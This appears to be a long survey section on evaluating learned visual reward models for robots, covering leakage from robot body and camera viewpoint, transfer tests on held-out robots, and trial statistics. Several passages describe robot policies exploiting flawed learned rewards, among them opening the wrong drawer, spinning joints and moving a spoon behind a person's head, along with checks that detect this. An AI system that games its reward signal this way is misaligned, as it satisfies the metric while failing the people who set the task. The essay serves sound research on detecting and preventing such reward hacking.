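Giving GPT-5 written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures raised its agreement with people by about 8% on the simplest tasks, and adding a reward for every frame of those videos raised it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The paper suggests that vision-language models have trouble matching a written description to what a failure looks like on a particular robot from a particular viewpoint. If so, examples of other robots failing will only partly substitute for examples of the new robot failing.

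One objection to collecting robot failures is that vision-language models have already learned from many accidents and mistakes on the internet. *Position* replies that those examples rarely show robots and don't include people's judgements of how bad the behaviour was. Another objection is that collecting failures is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so the model should estimate its own uncertainty instead. The reply is that a model trained only on successes cannot learn how often it mistakes failures for successes. This applies separately to each robot body. A Franka may drop a cup because it closed its fingers too early, while a suction gripper may lose its seal halfway through a lift, and examples of the first failure don't show how often the model would miss the second.

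Invented failures only partly fill this gap because they don't show a robot fumbling. Changing the instruction leaves a video of a robot skilfully doing something else, and cutting a video short leaves a good attempt that stops early. *Position* therefore asks labs to release the failures they already record in routine work instead of discarding them. It also calls for benchmarks with frame-by-frame scores from people, since many current labels come from rules or from other models. To test transfer, those benchmarks would need failures from many robot bodies, filmed from several viewpoints.

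A lab with an unusual robot can record a few dozen attempts, including failures, and check whether a general model ranks them correctly. If it doesn't, fine-tuning may help. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on a separate collection of about 11,000 mostly simulated successes and failures, which took around eight hours on one graphics card. Kendall's tau rose from 0.44 to 0.79, while fine-tuning plain Qwen3-VL in the same way gave only 0.07. A few dozen videos would probably help less, and some of them should be held out for testing.

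## Checking whether the reward still responds to the body or the camera

A reward can rank one robot's attempts correctly and still depend on the robot's body or the camera viewpoint. Detecting this leakage requires changing the body or the camera while the objects stay in place, then checking whether the score changes.

### Training a new classifier on the features

The first check is to train a new classifier to identify the body from the reward's frozen features, using equal numbers of existing frames from two bodies. The classifier should be new because an old one may miss information about the body that is still in the features.

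The test should be run separately on frames at each level of progress. Otherwise even a perfect count of the delivered blocks would help to identify the long stick, because it never has exactly one or two blocks in the zone.

Classifier accuracy well above 50% shows that the features contain information about the body, but the reward could give that information zero weight. Training the classifier on the score alone tests whether the reward uses it. If the classifier can predict the body from the score when progress is fixed, the reward depends on the body. Accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence of independence from the body, partly because the robot will later reach states that the videos don't contain.

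Recorded videos also can't show how a model responds when only one thing changes. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) examines this problem in robot policies. One experiment changed the pixels of the robot and background but kept those of the target object, and the policies' estimates of a drawer's position shifted by 11 to 17 mm on average, depending on the policy. The same experiment would work on a reward.

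### Swapping the body and moving the camera

In a simulator, one can load a different robot into the same scene. On a real table, a person can photograph the objects with a hand beside them, then with the gripper in the same place. An invented example uses two positions of the objects:

| Body in the picture | Objects far from the goal | Objects at the goal | Task effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
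| Robot | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Body effect | 0.3 | 0.3 | |

Moving the objects to the goal raises the reward by 0.5 for either body (the task effect, read across a row). Replacing the human with the robot lowers it by 0.3 wherever the objects are (the body effect, read down a column). The reward therefore depends on the body, even though it responds to the task equally well on both. A success threshold of 0.7, which works for the human, would reject every success by the robot.

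If the robot's score at the goal were 0.2, its task effect would be only 0.1. This fault would be worse because the body would weaken the signal the robot learns from. If that score were 0.05, the reward would be higher with the objects far from the goal. All four cells are needed to tell these cases apart.

One picture per cell is too few, because a single pose may happen to score well. Photographing each body in many poses, with the objects left in place, is better because the spread of the scores shows how much the robot could gain by moving only its arm.

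Tu and colleagues measure sensitivity to the camera similarly, using the standard deviation of a model's predictions for the same state across viewpoints. Leakage can depend on both the model and the task. After they fine-tuned Robometer on ordinary images of a cube-pushing task, its average error was 0.074 from familiar horizontal angles and 0.163 from distant ones. On a cube-picking task, the error was slightly lower from the distant angles than from the familiar ones.

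With their survey, Liang and colleagues released RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots. They tested seven models that accept several cameras by changing which camera was in the main input slot. Some models give different answers when they score the same video twice, so the test also needs a rerun with the cameras unchanged for comparison. For all seven models, changing the main camera altered the predicted direction of progress more often than a rerun did, by 10 to 49 percentage points. The test used only 18 clips, but the effect is large enough to make it worth repeating on any multi-camera reward.

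### Masking, replaying and changing the speed

Masking parts of the image shows which parts the score depends on. If covering the objects hardly changes the score, the reward probably depends on something else. If covering the robot changes the score, the reward depends on the robot. This is sometimes justified, for example when the robot's position shows whether the gripper has let go.

A patch also makes the picture unfamiliar, so the test needs a control, such as an equally large patch over the background. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) used a rendering control when it removed robot parts or objects from one camera view. In the view of the whole scene, the gripper's palm was an important cue for two policies, π0.5 and GR00T. This is unsurprising because a policy has to steer the gripper, but the same reliance on the palm would be a warning sign in a reward.

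The mask also needs checking. *Cloak* (2026) warns that learned masks can label objects as part of the robot, miss some of the robot, and fail on thin structures. If a mask covers the cup along with the gripper, a drop in the score doesn't show that the reward depends on the body. Even an accurate mask leaves the robot's outline visible, which the policies in *Shadow* could use.

The next check is to replay the arm's movement from a successful run with the gripper open, so that only the robot moves. The objects should stay in view, since removing them could lower the reward by itself. The task makes no progress during the replay, so any rise in the reward comes from the robot's motion.

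RRM-Bench-1K includes natural failures of this kind, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. Liang and colleagues combined these with attempts that used the wrong object or destination, for a total of 34 failures. They measured the share of failures whose final score reached the median for complete successes. It was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, the best model, 9% for Robometer and 72% for VLAC-8B.

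The robot may collect reward during an episode even if its final score is low, so a low final score doesn't show that the reward is sound. Some reward for approaching an object is useful, but hovering beside it for a whole episode could earn more than finishing the task. The replay should therefore include hovering, and the comparison should use total reward over the episode.

The last check is whether speed affects the score, which should be the same for a given arrangement of the objects whether the robot took two seconds or ten to reach it. A good test inserts a pause halfway through the video or holds the last frame of an unfinished attempt. If the score keeps rising while nothing moves, the reward is following elapsed time, which differs between fast and slow bodies. Slowing the whole video down is a poor test for a model like Robometer, which always receives eight evenly spaced frames,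 because those frames would be almost the same at either speed.

Liang and colleagues looked at 131 runs in which the robot lost progress or never finished. For 17 of 27 models, the score correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the state of the task in most of these runs. The share of runs was 75% for Robometer and 39% for the general model GPT-6.1 Sol. The typical gap between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05 for any model, so this is more a common tendency than a severe fault.

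### Which leaks a robot can exploit

The robot in the two-by-two example loses 0.3 at every step, whatever it does. Over an eight-step episode, this lowers every policy's total by 2.4 and leaves the best policy unchanged. A robot that moves the objects to the goal at the fourth step and leaves them there earns three scores of 0.1 and five of 0.6, for a total of 3.3. A robot that never moves them earns 0.8. Without the loss, the totals would be 5.7 and 3.2, so the gap is 2.5 either way.

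The offset matters if success ends the episode. The successful robot now gets three scores of 0.1 and one of 0.6, for a total of 0.9, which is still more than the 0.8 for doing nothing. But with the extra 0.3 per step, success totals 2.1 and doing nothing totals 3.2, so the robot would learn to leave the task unfinished to keep the episode going.

A negative offset, by contrast, favors short episodes. XIRL's reward, for example, is never above zero. If knocking a block off the table ended the episode, a robot that hadn't yet learned the task could get a higher total reward by doing that immediately.

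A cue that the robot can control is more dangerous because the robot can raise its score without touching the objects. Suppose the reward adds a bonus b whenever the arm is in the demonstrators' final pose. In the fixed eight-step episode, holding that pose from the start earns 8(0.1 + b). Moving the objects first and then holding the pose for the last four steps earns 3.3 + 4b, so posing from the start earns more if b is above 0.625. Even a very small bonus can stop the robot from learning to move the objects, because until it discovers how, posing is the best behaviour it knows.

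The same distinction applies to cameras. A fixed camera can add an offset to the reward that the robot can't change, but a wrist camera moves with the arm, so the robot could search for viewpoints that score well. This kind of exploitation is plausible but hasn't been measured.

### How the body and camera get into the reward

A reward can respond to the body if it is based on distance to a goal image that contains one. It can then rise when the robot puts its arm where the demonstrator's was. The encoder can also be at fault. When XIRL is trained partly on failures, it rewards the ends of failed runs, even though Mattson and colleagues computed its goal embedding only from successes. The encoder had probably learned to treat the ends of all videos alike, but it is unknown whether it recognised them by the body's position.

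A learned reward can also respond to the body through episode length. Methods that learn from preferences often add up the predicted reward over all the frames in a video and compare the totals. If every frame of the block task scored 0.5, an average long-stick video would total 24 and an average gripper video 55.4, even though their frames score the same. Mattson and colleagues based their preference labels on the average true reward per step because the long stick finishes sooner. Their model still compared totals, so it could have learned to correct for the length of each body's videos, but they didn't test whether it did.

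Approach motions influence the reward because they come just before success in almost every demonstration. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) shows a failed pouring attempt that a human scored 0.4, but Robometer's score climbed to 0.77 because the cup had moved in the right way.

Occlusion makes the score depend on how much of the scene the robot's body hides. Liang and colleagues found that most models still predicted progress when the camera showed nothing relevant. In 22 such videos, six of seven general vision-language models predicted a rise in 55% to 99% of comparisons between two frames. None of the models they tested could indicate that it lacked evidence. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model that also estimates its own confidence, which might help. A robot could in principle learn to hide an object at the right moment, but nobody seems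 to have measured this with a learned visual reward.

Finally, one body may be over-represented among the successes, an imbalance that made RoboReward less accurate. No published test shows a policy exploiting this imbalance, but one might do so by making the robot look more like the over-represented body, for instance by holding a similar pose.

### Policies that exploited a learned reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied rewards that pass ordinary tests but fail when used to train a policy. For each of three simulated tasks, they mixed random actions into an expert policy to produce better and worse runs. They then trained a reward on 52,326 pairs of runs, each labelled by which run scored higher under the true reward. They trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the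 true one, with three random seeds each.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the successful policy. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the reward, and the failure came from the reward.

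In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The training runs contained a slight correlation between fast joints and high reward, and the policy pushed joint speed far beyond anything in those runs. Removing the joint angles and speeds from the reward's input greatly improved performance. In the feeding task, the reward used the spoon's signed distance in front of the mouth instead of the total distance between them. In almost every training run, the spoon approached from the front, where the two measures agree. The policy raised its score by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

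Leaving important information out of the reward's input was just as harmful. When the input omitted the food, feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot spilled the food before bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited observations.

These rewards took numbers rather than camera images as input, and the body never changed, so the study doesn't measure transfer. But the robot does control its joint speed, which is a property of the body. Joint speed had almost no effect on the reward's accuracy before training, so a check on recorded runs alone would probably have missed the reward's response to it.

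*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of rewards that use camera images. The researchers trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using either Robometer's score or the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward. They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training. Each figure is a percentage of attempts, with 512 test scenes in simulation and 120 trials per row on the real arm.

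| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| True task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Robometer, other drawers reset | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Training with Robometer made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would have thought the training had worked. RoboReward had a similar effect in simulation.

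The explanation also helps with other leaks. If training maximises reward while penalising distance from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, where r is the attempt's reward and β is the penalty's strength. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

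Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt scored its group's average and β were 1, the share of successes would rise from 17% to 23% and the share of wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%, while the share of other failures would fall.

The usual accuracy figure hides this problem. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures were easy to recognise. It outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

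The misleading cue in CriticHack was an object. The closest case involving a body is the attempt to reproduce WHIRL, where a poorly erased arm sometimes earned reward by itself. No controlled experiment has yet shown a policy exploiting the body's appearance or the camera's position in a learned visual reward. The results on joint speed and drawers make such exploitation likely where the policy can control what leaks into the reward, but its frequency and size are unknown.

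### Remedies and what they cost

Luo and colleagues turned their explanation into a check that can be run before training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt by outcome, score it with the reward, and compare the average scores for each outcome. If a bad outcome scores higher than the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. They predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and made seven of those predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

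For leakage, the outcomes could include "arm in the final pose, objects untouched" or "object hidden behind the gripper". The check can only assess behaviour that the starting policy already shows, so it would have missed the spinning arm if the arm had not spun in any early run.

If the check fails, the robot's own attempts can supply new negative examples. AVID did this throughout training, which took more than 120 key presses per task. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared this source with three others by fine-tuning Robometer on failures from each. They used each version to train a Franka arm on three tasks, with 20 test trials per task. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the fine-tuned versions.

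| Source of failures | What it costs | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|
| A person guides the arm through a failure, then replays it | About twice the robot time of an ordinary attempt, plus labelling | Tested only with 5 per task |
| The policy's own attempts | Robot time and labelling | 10 per task helped; 20 were worse than none |
| A person fails by hand | Labelling, but no robot | Little change from 5 to 20 per task |
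| Scripted failures in a simulated copy of the scene | Building the scene once; labels are automatic | Helped up to 10 per task; 25 to 30 were worse than none |

The last column shows accuracy on recorded attempts. Larger sets also meant longer training, so the harm may come from the training time rather than the extra failures.

A model could also learn from the human videos that a hand means failure, because each task had 19 human failures and only one human success, while most of the successes showed a robot. The test videos contained only robots, so they couldn't show whether this happened. Including as many human successes as human failures would be a simple precaution.

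Counterfactual pairs address leakage more directly. Pairs with the same label should differ only in the body, and pairs with different labels should differ only in the objects, as in same-task scoring. Both kinds are quick to make in a simulator but slow on a real table, where someone has to put everything back by hand. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues simulated failures, including a robot that makes the right movement without closing its gripper, but they didn't swap one robot for another.

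A simulator can also repair the reward without new labels. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues moved every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its starting place, re-rendered the images, and scored those. This removed almost all of the increase in wrong-drawer failures (last row of the CriticHack table). Putting the arm in a standard pose before rendering might remove a pose cue in the same way, though nobody has reported trying it. The standard pose would also hide whether the robot was still holding the object.

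An ensemble combines several separately trained reward models and gives their score less weight when they disagree. This multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring, and it helps only if the models make different mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward both scored wrong-drawer failures well above average in CriticHack, so averaging the two would not have fixed the problem. Likewise, models trained on the same videos are likely to share an unwanted response to the body or camera.

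Keeping the policy close to its starting point is not a reliable substitute for a better reward. Luo and colleagues found that gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. When Tien and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the training data, the policy exploited that too and performed even worse.

Human checks are still necessary because scores on recorded videos poorly predict what a policy will learn. Mattson and colleagues tested rewards on the medium stick, a body absent from training. XIRL trained on mixed data ordered 75% of pairs correctly, but its policy couldn't get a block near the zone. A version that aligned only videos of similar quality ordered 71% correctly, yet its policy did much better. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.40) between ranking quality and success after training, and that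 correlation could be due to chance.

A success label from a person at the end of each episode isn't enough either. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues included one in all their training on the real arm, but with the original Robometer, success at stacking cups still fell from 45% to 5%. Robometer gave a score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups in the scene were already stacked. Someone should therefore watch a sample of attempts at regular intervals during training and count both the successes and the particular failures that the earlier checks suggested.

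## Testing the reward on robots and cameras it has not seen

Showing that a learned reward will train a new robot requires a test in which a held-out robot learns the task from that reward alone. Easier checks can rule out a bad reward, but they can't show that a promising one will work. Checking how well the reward ranks recorded videos of the new robot takes much less effort, but Mattson and colleagues found that this can lead to choosing the wrong reward.

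### Why ranking recorded videos is not enough

Mattson and colleagues trained each reward on videos of three bodies from the block task, the long stick, short stick and gripper, then used it to train the fourth, the medium stick. They made videos of mixed quality by adding increasing amounts of randomness to the actions of policies trained on the true reward. Each body had 200 training videos and 400 test videos, divided evenly by number of blocks delivered.

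They compared six learned rewards:

- XIRL trained only on successful videos, as its designers intended.
- XIRL trained on the mixed videos.
- XIRL-Buckets, which sorts the mixed videos into 18 groups of similar quality and aligns videos only within a group.
- X-RLHF, which learns a reward directly from pairs of videos, each with a label for the better one.
- XTriplets, which takes three ranked videos and makes the features of the middle one closer to the best than to the worst. Its reward is then the distance to the goal, as in XIRL.
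- A goal classifier, which learns to tell images of the finished task from other frames.

To measure ranking, they computed Kendall's tau on the medium stick's 400 test videos. For each pair of videos, one checks whether the video with the higher total true reward also has the higher total learned reward. If there are no ties,

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

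The 400 videos form 79,800 pairs.

| Reward | Quality labels | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | Policy for the medium stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successes only | None | 0.78 | 84% | Delivers all three blocks |
| X-RLHF | 5,000 comparisons | 0.80 | 85% | Good, but often stops short of three |
| XIRL-Buckets | About 600 ratings | 0.52 | 71% | Slightly worse than X-RLHF |
| XIRL, mixed videos | None | 0.61 | 75% | Gets no block near the zone |
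| Goal classifier | None | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |
| XTriplets | Up to 128,000 triplets | 0.44 | 67% | Poor |

The policy results come from five training runs per reward, with 50 test episodes at each evaluation. Of XIRL on mixed videos and XIRL-Buckets, the reward with the better tau was the one whose policy failed completely. The result for XTriplets is less clear, because the paper describes its policy as similar to the goal classifier's in one place and far better in another.

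Mattson and colleagues suggest that a reward can rank most videos correctly and still be wrong in a small but critical set of states. In an invented example, four recorded runs deliver zero, one, two and three blocks. Reward A scores them 1, 3, 2 and 4, which puts five of the six pairs in the right order, for a tau of 0.67. Reward B scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a tau of 1. But B would give 6 to a robot that parks beside the zone without touching a block, while A would give it 0. No recorded run includes this behaviour, so it can't affect tau. A robot that maximises B will park beside the zone, whereas one that maximises A will deliver all three blocks.

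Something similar probably happened when XIRL trained on mixed videos and came to reward the ends of failed runs. XIRL-Buckets avoids much of this problem because it never matches the end of a failure with the end of a success. But it also never compares videos from different groups, so it isn't trained to order them by total score. This may be why it ranked videos poorly even though its reward guided the robot well within an episode.

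Quality labels therefore repaired much of the damage from failed demonstrations, but not all. X-RLHF's reward rose in steps as blocks entered the zone and gave little guidance in between. Its policies tried to push in as many blocks as possible at once, and the reward increased little after the second block. The labels came from the true reward, so the experiment shows only what accurate labels can do. People would make some mistakes, and might judge a slow body more harshly than a fast one.

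Ranking can still be informative. Liang and colleagues trained three versions of Robometer on simulated tasks and tested them on new tasks with the same robot. Tau was 0.63 for the version trained only on progress labels, 0.74 with comparisons between videos added, and 0.92 with failures added as well. On the two tasks where they trained policies, the policies learned fastest with the version that had the highest tau.

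How much ranking matters depends on how the reward will be used. In the survey that introduced RRM-Bench-1K, Liang and colleagues found that the tenth of runs RoboReward scored highest contained about twice as many full successes as a random tenth would. But its score fell in only 4.4% of the steps where the robot lost progress. Such a reward could help choose recordings for a policy to copy, yet fail to discourage a robot in training from undoing its own work.

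### Holding out bodies, cameras and tasks

A test of transfer should change the body and the camera separately and then together, because a reward may tolerate either change alone but not both. This is a possible plan for three robot bodies and three cameras:

| Body | Front camera | Side camera | Overhead camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fingered gripper | Train | Train | New camera |
| Five-fingered hand | Train | New combination | New camera |
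| Suction cup | New body | New body | New body and new camera |

The reward is trained on videos from the three cells marked "Train", then tested on each cell separately. The tests on the three training cells use new runs and show how well the reward works without transfer.

Suppose policies succeed 80% of the time in the training cells, 70% with the new camera and 60% with the new body. If the two losses add up, success should be about 50% when both change. A result of 20% would mean that changing both does more harm than the two separate losses combined, perhaps because the suction cup hides the object only in views from above.

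The "new combination" cell tests whether the reward has learned a separate rule for each pairing of body and camera. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) makes a similar distinction for tasks. A new task is easier for a robot that has supplied data on other tasks than for a robot that has supplied no data.

If a test doesn't vary the robot body and the camera view independently, their effects can be impossible to separate. The *RoboGaze* (2026) benchmark evaluates generated robot videos. Every humanoid clip has a first-person view, every two-armed clip a view from above, and every one-armed clip a view from the front. If a model did badly on the two-armed clips, the cause could be the arms or the camera view.

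A reward that accepts a new task from an instruction or a video needs the same nine tests repeated on a task absent from training, for a total of 18 conditions. XIRL learns one task at a time, so it needs only the original nine. Ideally, a lab would also hold out each body and each camera in turn, which means training nine rewards. A lab that can't train that many should hold out the body and camera that differ most from the others.

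The policy must receive the same inputs in every column, as it does in the block task, where it never uses the camera image. If it also used the overhead image, it might fail even with a perfect reward because it can't interpret the view.

### Keeping near-duplicates out of training

The training videos did not include the medium stick, but its length and speed lie between those of the two sticks they did include. XIRL's tau was higher on the medium stick (0.78) than on the gripper (0.72), which was in the training data. Success on the medium stick is therefore weak evidence that the reward transfers to bodies with a new shape.

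Ai and colleagues argue that knowing a robot is "unseen" is not enough to judge how hard the transfer is. They ask researchers to report how the robot differs from those in training, how it is controlled, and what data from it the method uses. They also distinguish transfers that keep the same motion from those that need a new strategy. For example, one robot might unfold a garment by shaking it, while another can't move fast enough and has to unfold it one section at a time. A reward learned from shaking passes a harder test if it also credits the second robot's progress.

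The training data should exclude every robot, real or simulated, that has the same arm or gripper as the test robot, and preferably every similar robot from the same manufacturer. If the pretraining data are unknown, a newly built robot is the safest choice for the test.

Tests on new cameras need similar care. Tu and colleagues put all the views of a run in either training or testing, because a model could otherwise match a test run to one from training and reproduce its score. They tested 17 simulated cameras, some up to 61 degrees outside the range of horizontal angles in training. However, they used some of the out-of-range cameras to decide when to stop training. Only the four cameras with a narrower field of view were used neither in training nor for that decision. On those four, giving the model the camera's position reduced its average error in a cube-picking task from 0.117 to 0.092.

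Held-out cameras should differ in zoom as well as position. In an example from *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, zooming the camera changed ReWiND's average reward by 42.2% and DiTaR's by 1.4%.

### Training the new robot

Once the conditions are fixed, the test could run like this:

1. Write down the rule for success before any training, such as "all three blocks in the zone at the last step". Compute it from the objects' positions, or ask a person who can't see the reward's scores.
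2. Choose the reward model's settings using only the training bodies and cameras, then freeze the model.
3. Run the leakage checks, and drop any reward that fails them badly.
4. Train at least five policies on the reward from different random seeds, and test the final policy from each run, even if an earlier version did better.
5. Report success separately for every body, camera and task.

The length of training should depend on the body, since policies learn much faster on some bodies than on others. Zakka and colleagues trained for 75,000 steps with the long stick and 500,000 with the gripper. A fair way to set the limit for each body is to measure how long a policy needs with the true reward, then train with every other reward for the same time.

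Policies trained on different rewards should also get the same tuning. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) tested a reward based on human movement on three robot hands learning to grasp and lift an object. The policies did about as well as those trained on a detailed hand-written reward. The researchers lowered the maximum learning rate for hands with more joints. They tried the same tuning on a policy trained only on the task reward, and it still failed to learn. Without that check, the tuning alone might have explained why the policies trained on the human-movement reward did better than this one.

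In real-robot trials, the operator can also influence the result, for instance by placing the objects in a way that slightly helps one policy. In *Being-H0.5* (2026), a program picks each starting arrangement from a fixed set and randomises the order of the policies, and the operator doesn't know which policy is running. The random order also prevents wear on the robot or a change in the light from favouring one policy.

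### What to compare it with

A success rate of 60% on a new robot means little by itself. Three more rewards, each used to train the same robot, help to explain it:

| Reward | What its result shows |
|---|---|
| The true reward | Whether this robot can learn the task in the time allowed |
| The same method, with videos of the target robot added to its training | How much performance the method loses because the body is new |
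| The same method, with the objects removed from every image | How often the robot can succeed without any information about the objects |

Suppose the true reward leads to 90% success and the reward trained on the target robot leads to 65%. Transfer then lowers success by only about 5 percentage points, and most of the shortfall comes from the method. If the reward trained on the target robot led to 88% success, the new body would account for most of the shortfall. If the reward without objects led to 55%, the task would be a poor test, since moving the arm to the right place would nearly always be enough.

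Training on a learned reward can work better than training on the true one, as XIRL's results on the block task showed. It is therefore useful to compare the learned reward with both a sparse true reward and a detailed one that also rewards partial progress, as *Rewarding DINO* does. A learned reward that beats only the sparse one may make learning easier without describing the task any better.

The objects need to be erased from the images rather than covered, because a grey patch over each block would still show where the block is, and a reward could learn the task from the patches. A simulator can render the images without the objects. On a real table, someone would have to inpaint the objects out of every image, including those the reward receives during training.

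### What 20 trials can settle

In the same-task scoring experiments, Chen and colleagues' robot closed a toy kitchen door in 13 of 20 trials with their best reward and in 5 of 20 with random actions. The 95% Wilson intervals for the success rate are about 43% to 82% with the best reward and about 11% to 47% with random actions.

Although the two intervals overlap slightly, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 62 percentage points, so the reward almost certainly helped, but the improvement could be small or large.

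Comparing two working rewards is harder. One version of Chen and colleagues' reward closed the door in 13 of 20 trials, and another did so in 9 of 20. The interval for the difference runs from −10 to 46 percentage points, so either version could be better. If the true success rates were 65% and 45%, the researchers would need about 96 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

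Larger differences take fewer trials to detect. Liang and colleagues' Franka went from 20% success to 85% with Robometer, which is too large a change to be luck even with 20 trials. Robometer's lead over RoboReward, which reached 55%, is much less certain, with an interval from about 2 to 53 points. These intervals cover only chance variation between trials. Another training run with the same reward might produce a better or worse policy, and more trials of the first policy would not reveal that.

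### Why the number of bodies matters more than the number of episodes

Running more episodes on one robot gives a more precise success rate for that robot, but doesn't measure how much other robots differ from it. Suppose a reward leads to an average success rate of 60% across all the bodies of interest, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between bodies. The table gives the typical error in estimating that average.

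| Held-out bodies | Episodes per body | Total episodes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 22 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 6 points |

Running fifty times as many episodes on one held-out body barely reduces the error. Testing on ten bodies reduces it by two thirds with a fifth of those episodes. Researchers also can't estimate the variation between bodies from a single held-out body, so they can't tell how large the error is.

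The same limit applies when a reward works on every body in the test. If it works on one randomly chosen body, we can say with 95% confidence only that it works on at least 5% of such bodies. The figure rises to 37% with three bodies, 74% with ten and 86% with 20. Robometer ranked attempts well on three robots absent from its training data, so by this calculation we can be 95% confident only that it would do so on at least 37% of similar robots. This assumes the three were chosen at random, but they were the robots that three universities happened to have.

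Testing on similar robot bodies gives less evidence of transfer than testing on distinct ones. Ten sticks of slightly different lengths would give a precise estimate of how well the reward works on sticks, but almost no information about suction cups. Zakka and colleagues held out each of the four block-task bodies in turn, which is better than holding out only the medium stick, but three of the four are sticks.

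The limit applies to cameras as well, though they are much easier to add. A simulator can render the same run from a hundred positions, while a hundred robots need a hundred rounds of policy training. Simulating the robot bodies still requires that training but avoids the cost of building them. A lab could then make a broad claim about the simulated bodies and a narrow one about the two or three real robots it owns.

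### Existing tests and what they leave out

No published benchmark covers the whole plan. X-REAL, Zakka and colleagues' set of pen-moving videos, has nine embodiments. Three are bare hands used in different ways, such as with only two fingers. The other six are ski gloves, a lobster-claw costume, kitchen tongs, tweezers, a reaching tool and a clamp. A human arm moves all of them, one camera on a tripod filmed every video, and there are only about ten videos per embodiment. Someone could hold out one embodiment and check the reward's scores on its videos, but could not train a policy on it because the dataset contains only recordings.

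*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to changing one thing at a time. Its benchmark has 2,792 test recordings and covers 15 simulated and 20 real tasks, all for two-armed robots. One set of tests changes the robot, and another changes the lighting, clutter and appearance of the scene. The recordings include errors that the robot ignores, fixes, or tries and fails to fix, so a model can't do well just by raising its score over time. The models' weaknesses persisted under both kinds of change.

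However, RoboValue has only one new robot in simulation and one in the real world. The cameras are on the robot's head and wrists, so changing the robot probably changes the viewpoint too. No test changes the robot and the scene together. Many of the models were also trained on their own data, which may include the "new" robot.

RRM-Bench-1K has more variety, with five robots, 52 tasks and up to three cameras per run. Its pairs of clear and obstructed views of the same run test the camera's effect well. Hiding the important part of the scene made nearly every model worse at judging whether progress was rising or falling. For the five models that accept separate camera inputs, an obstructed main view plus two other views worked better than a clear view alone. But the benchmark tests finished models on robots that some of them trained on, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a new body. RoboReward's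 benchmark has the same limitation for its own model, and Tu and colleagues' 17 cameras all film one type of arm.

Benchmarks for policies have the largest collections of new robot bodies. *AnyBody* (2025) reports separate scores for the robots used in training and for unseen ones. The policy in *OmniAct* (2026) succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 test episodes with randomly generated robots. Neither paper tests a learned reward, but their simulators could supply the bodies for such a test. One would train a reward on some of the robots, freeze it, use it to train a new policy for each of the others, and count successes with the simulator's rule for success.
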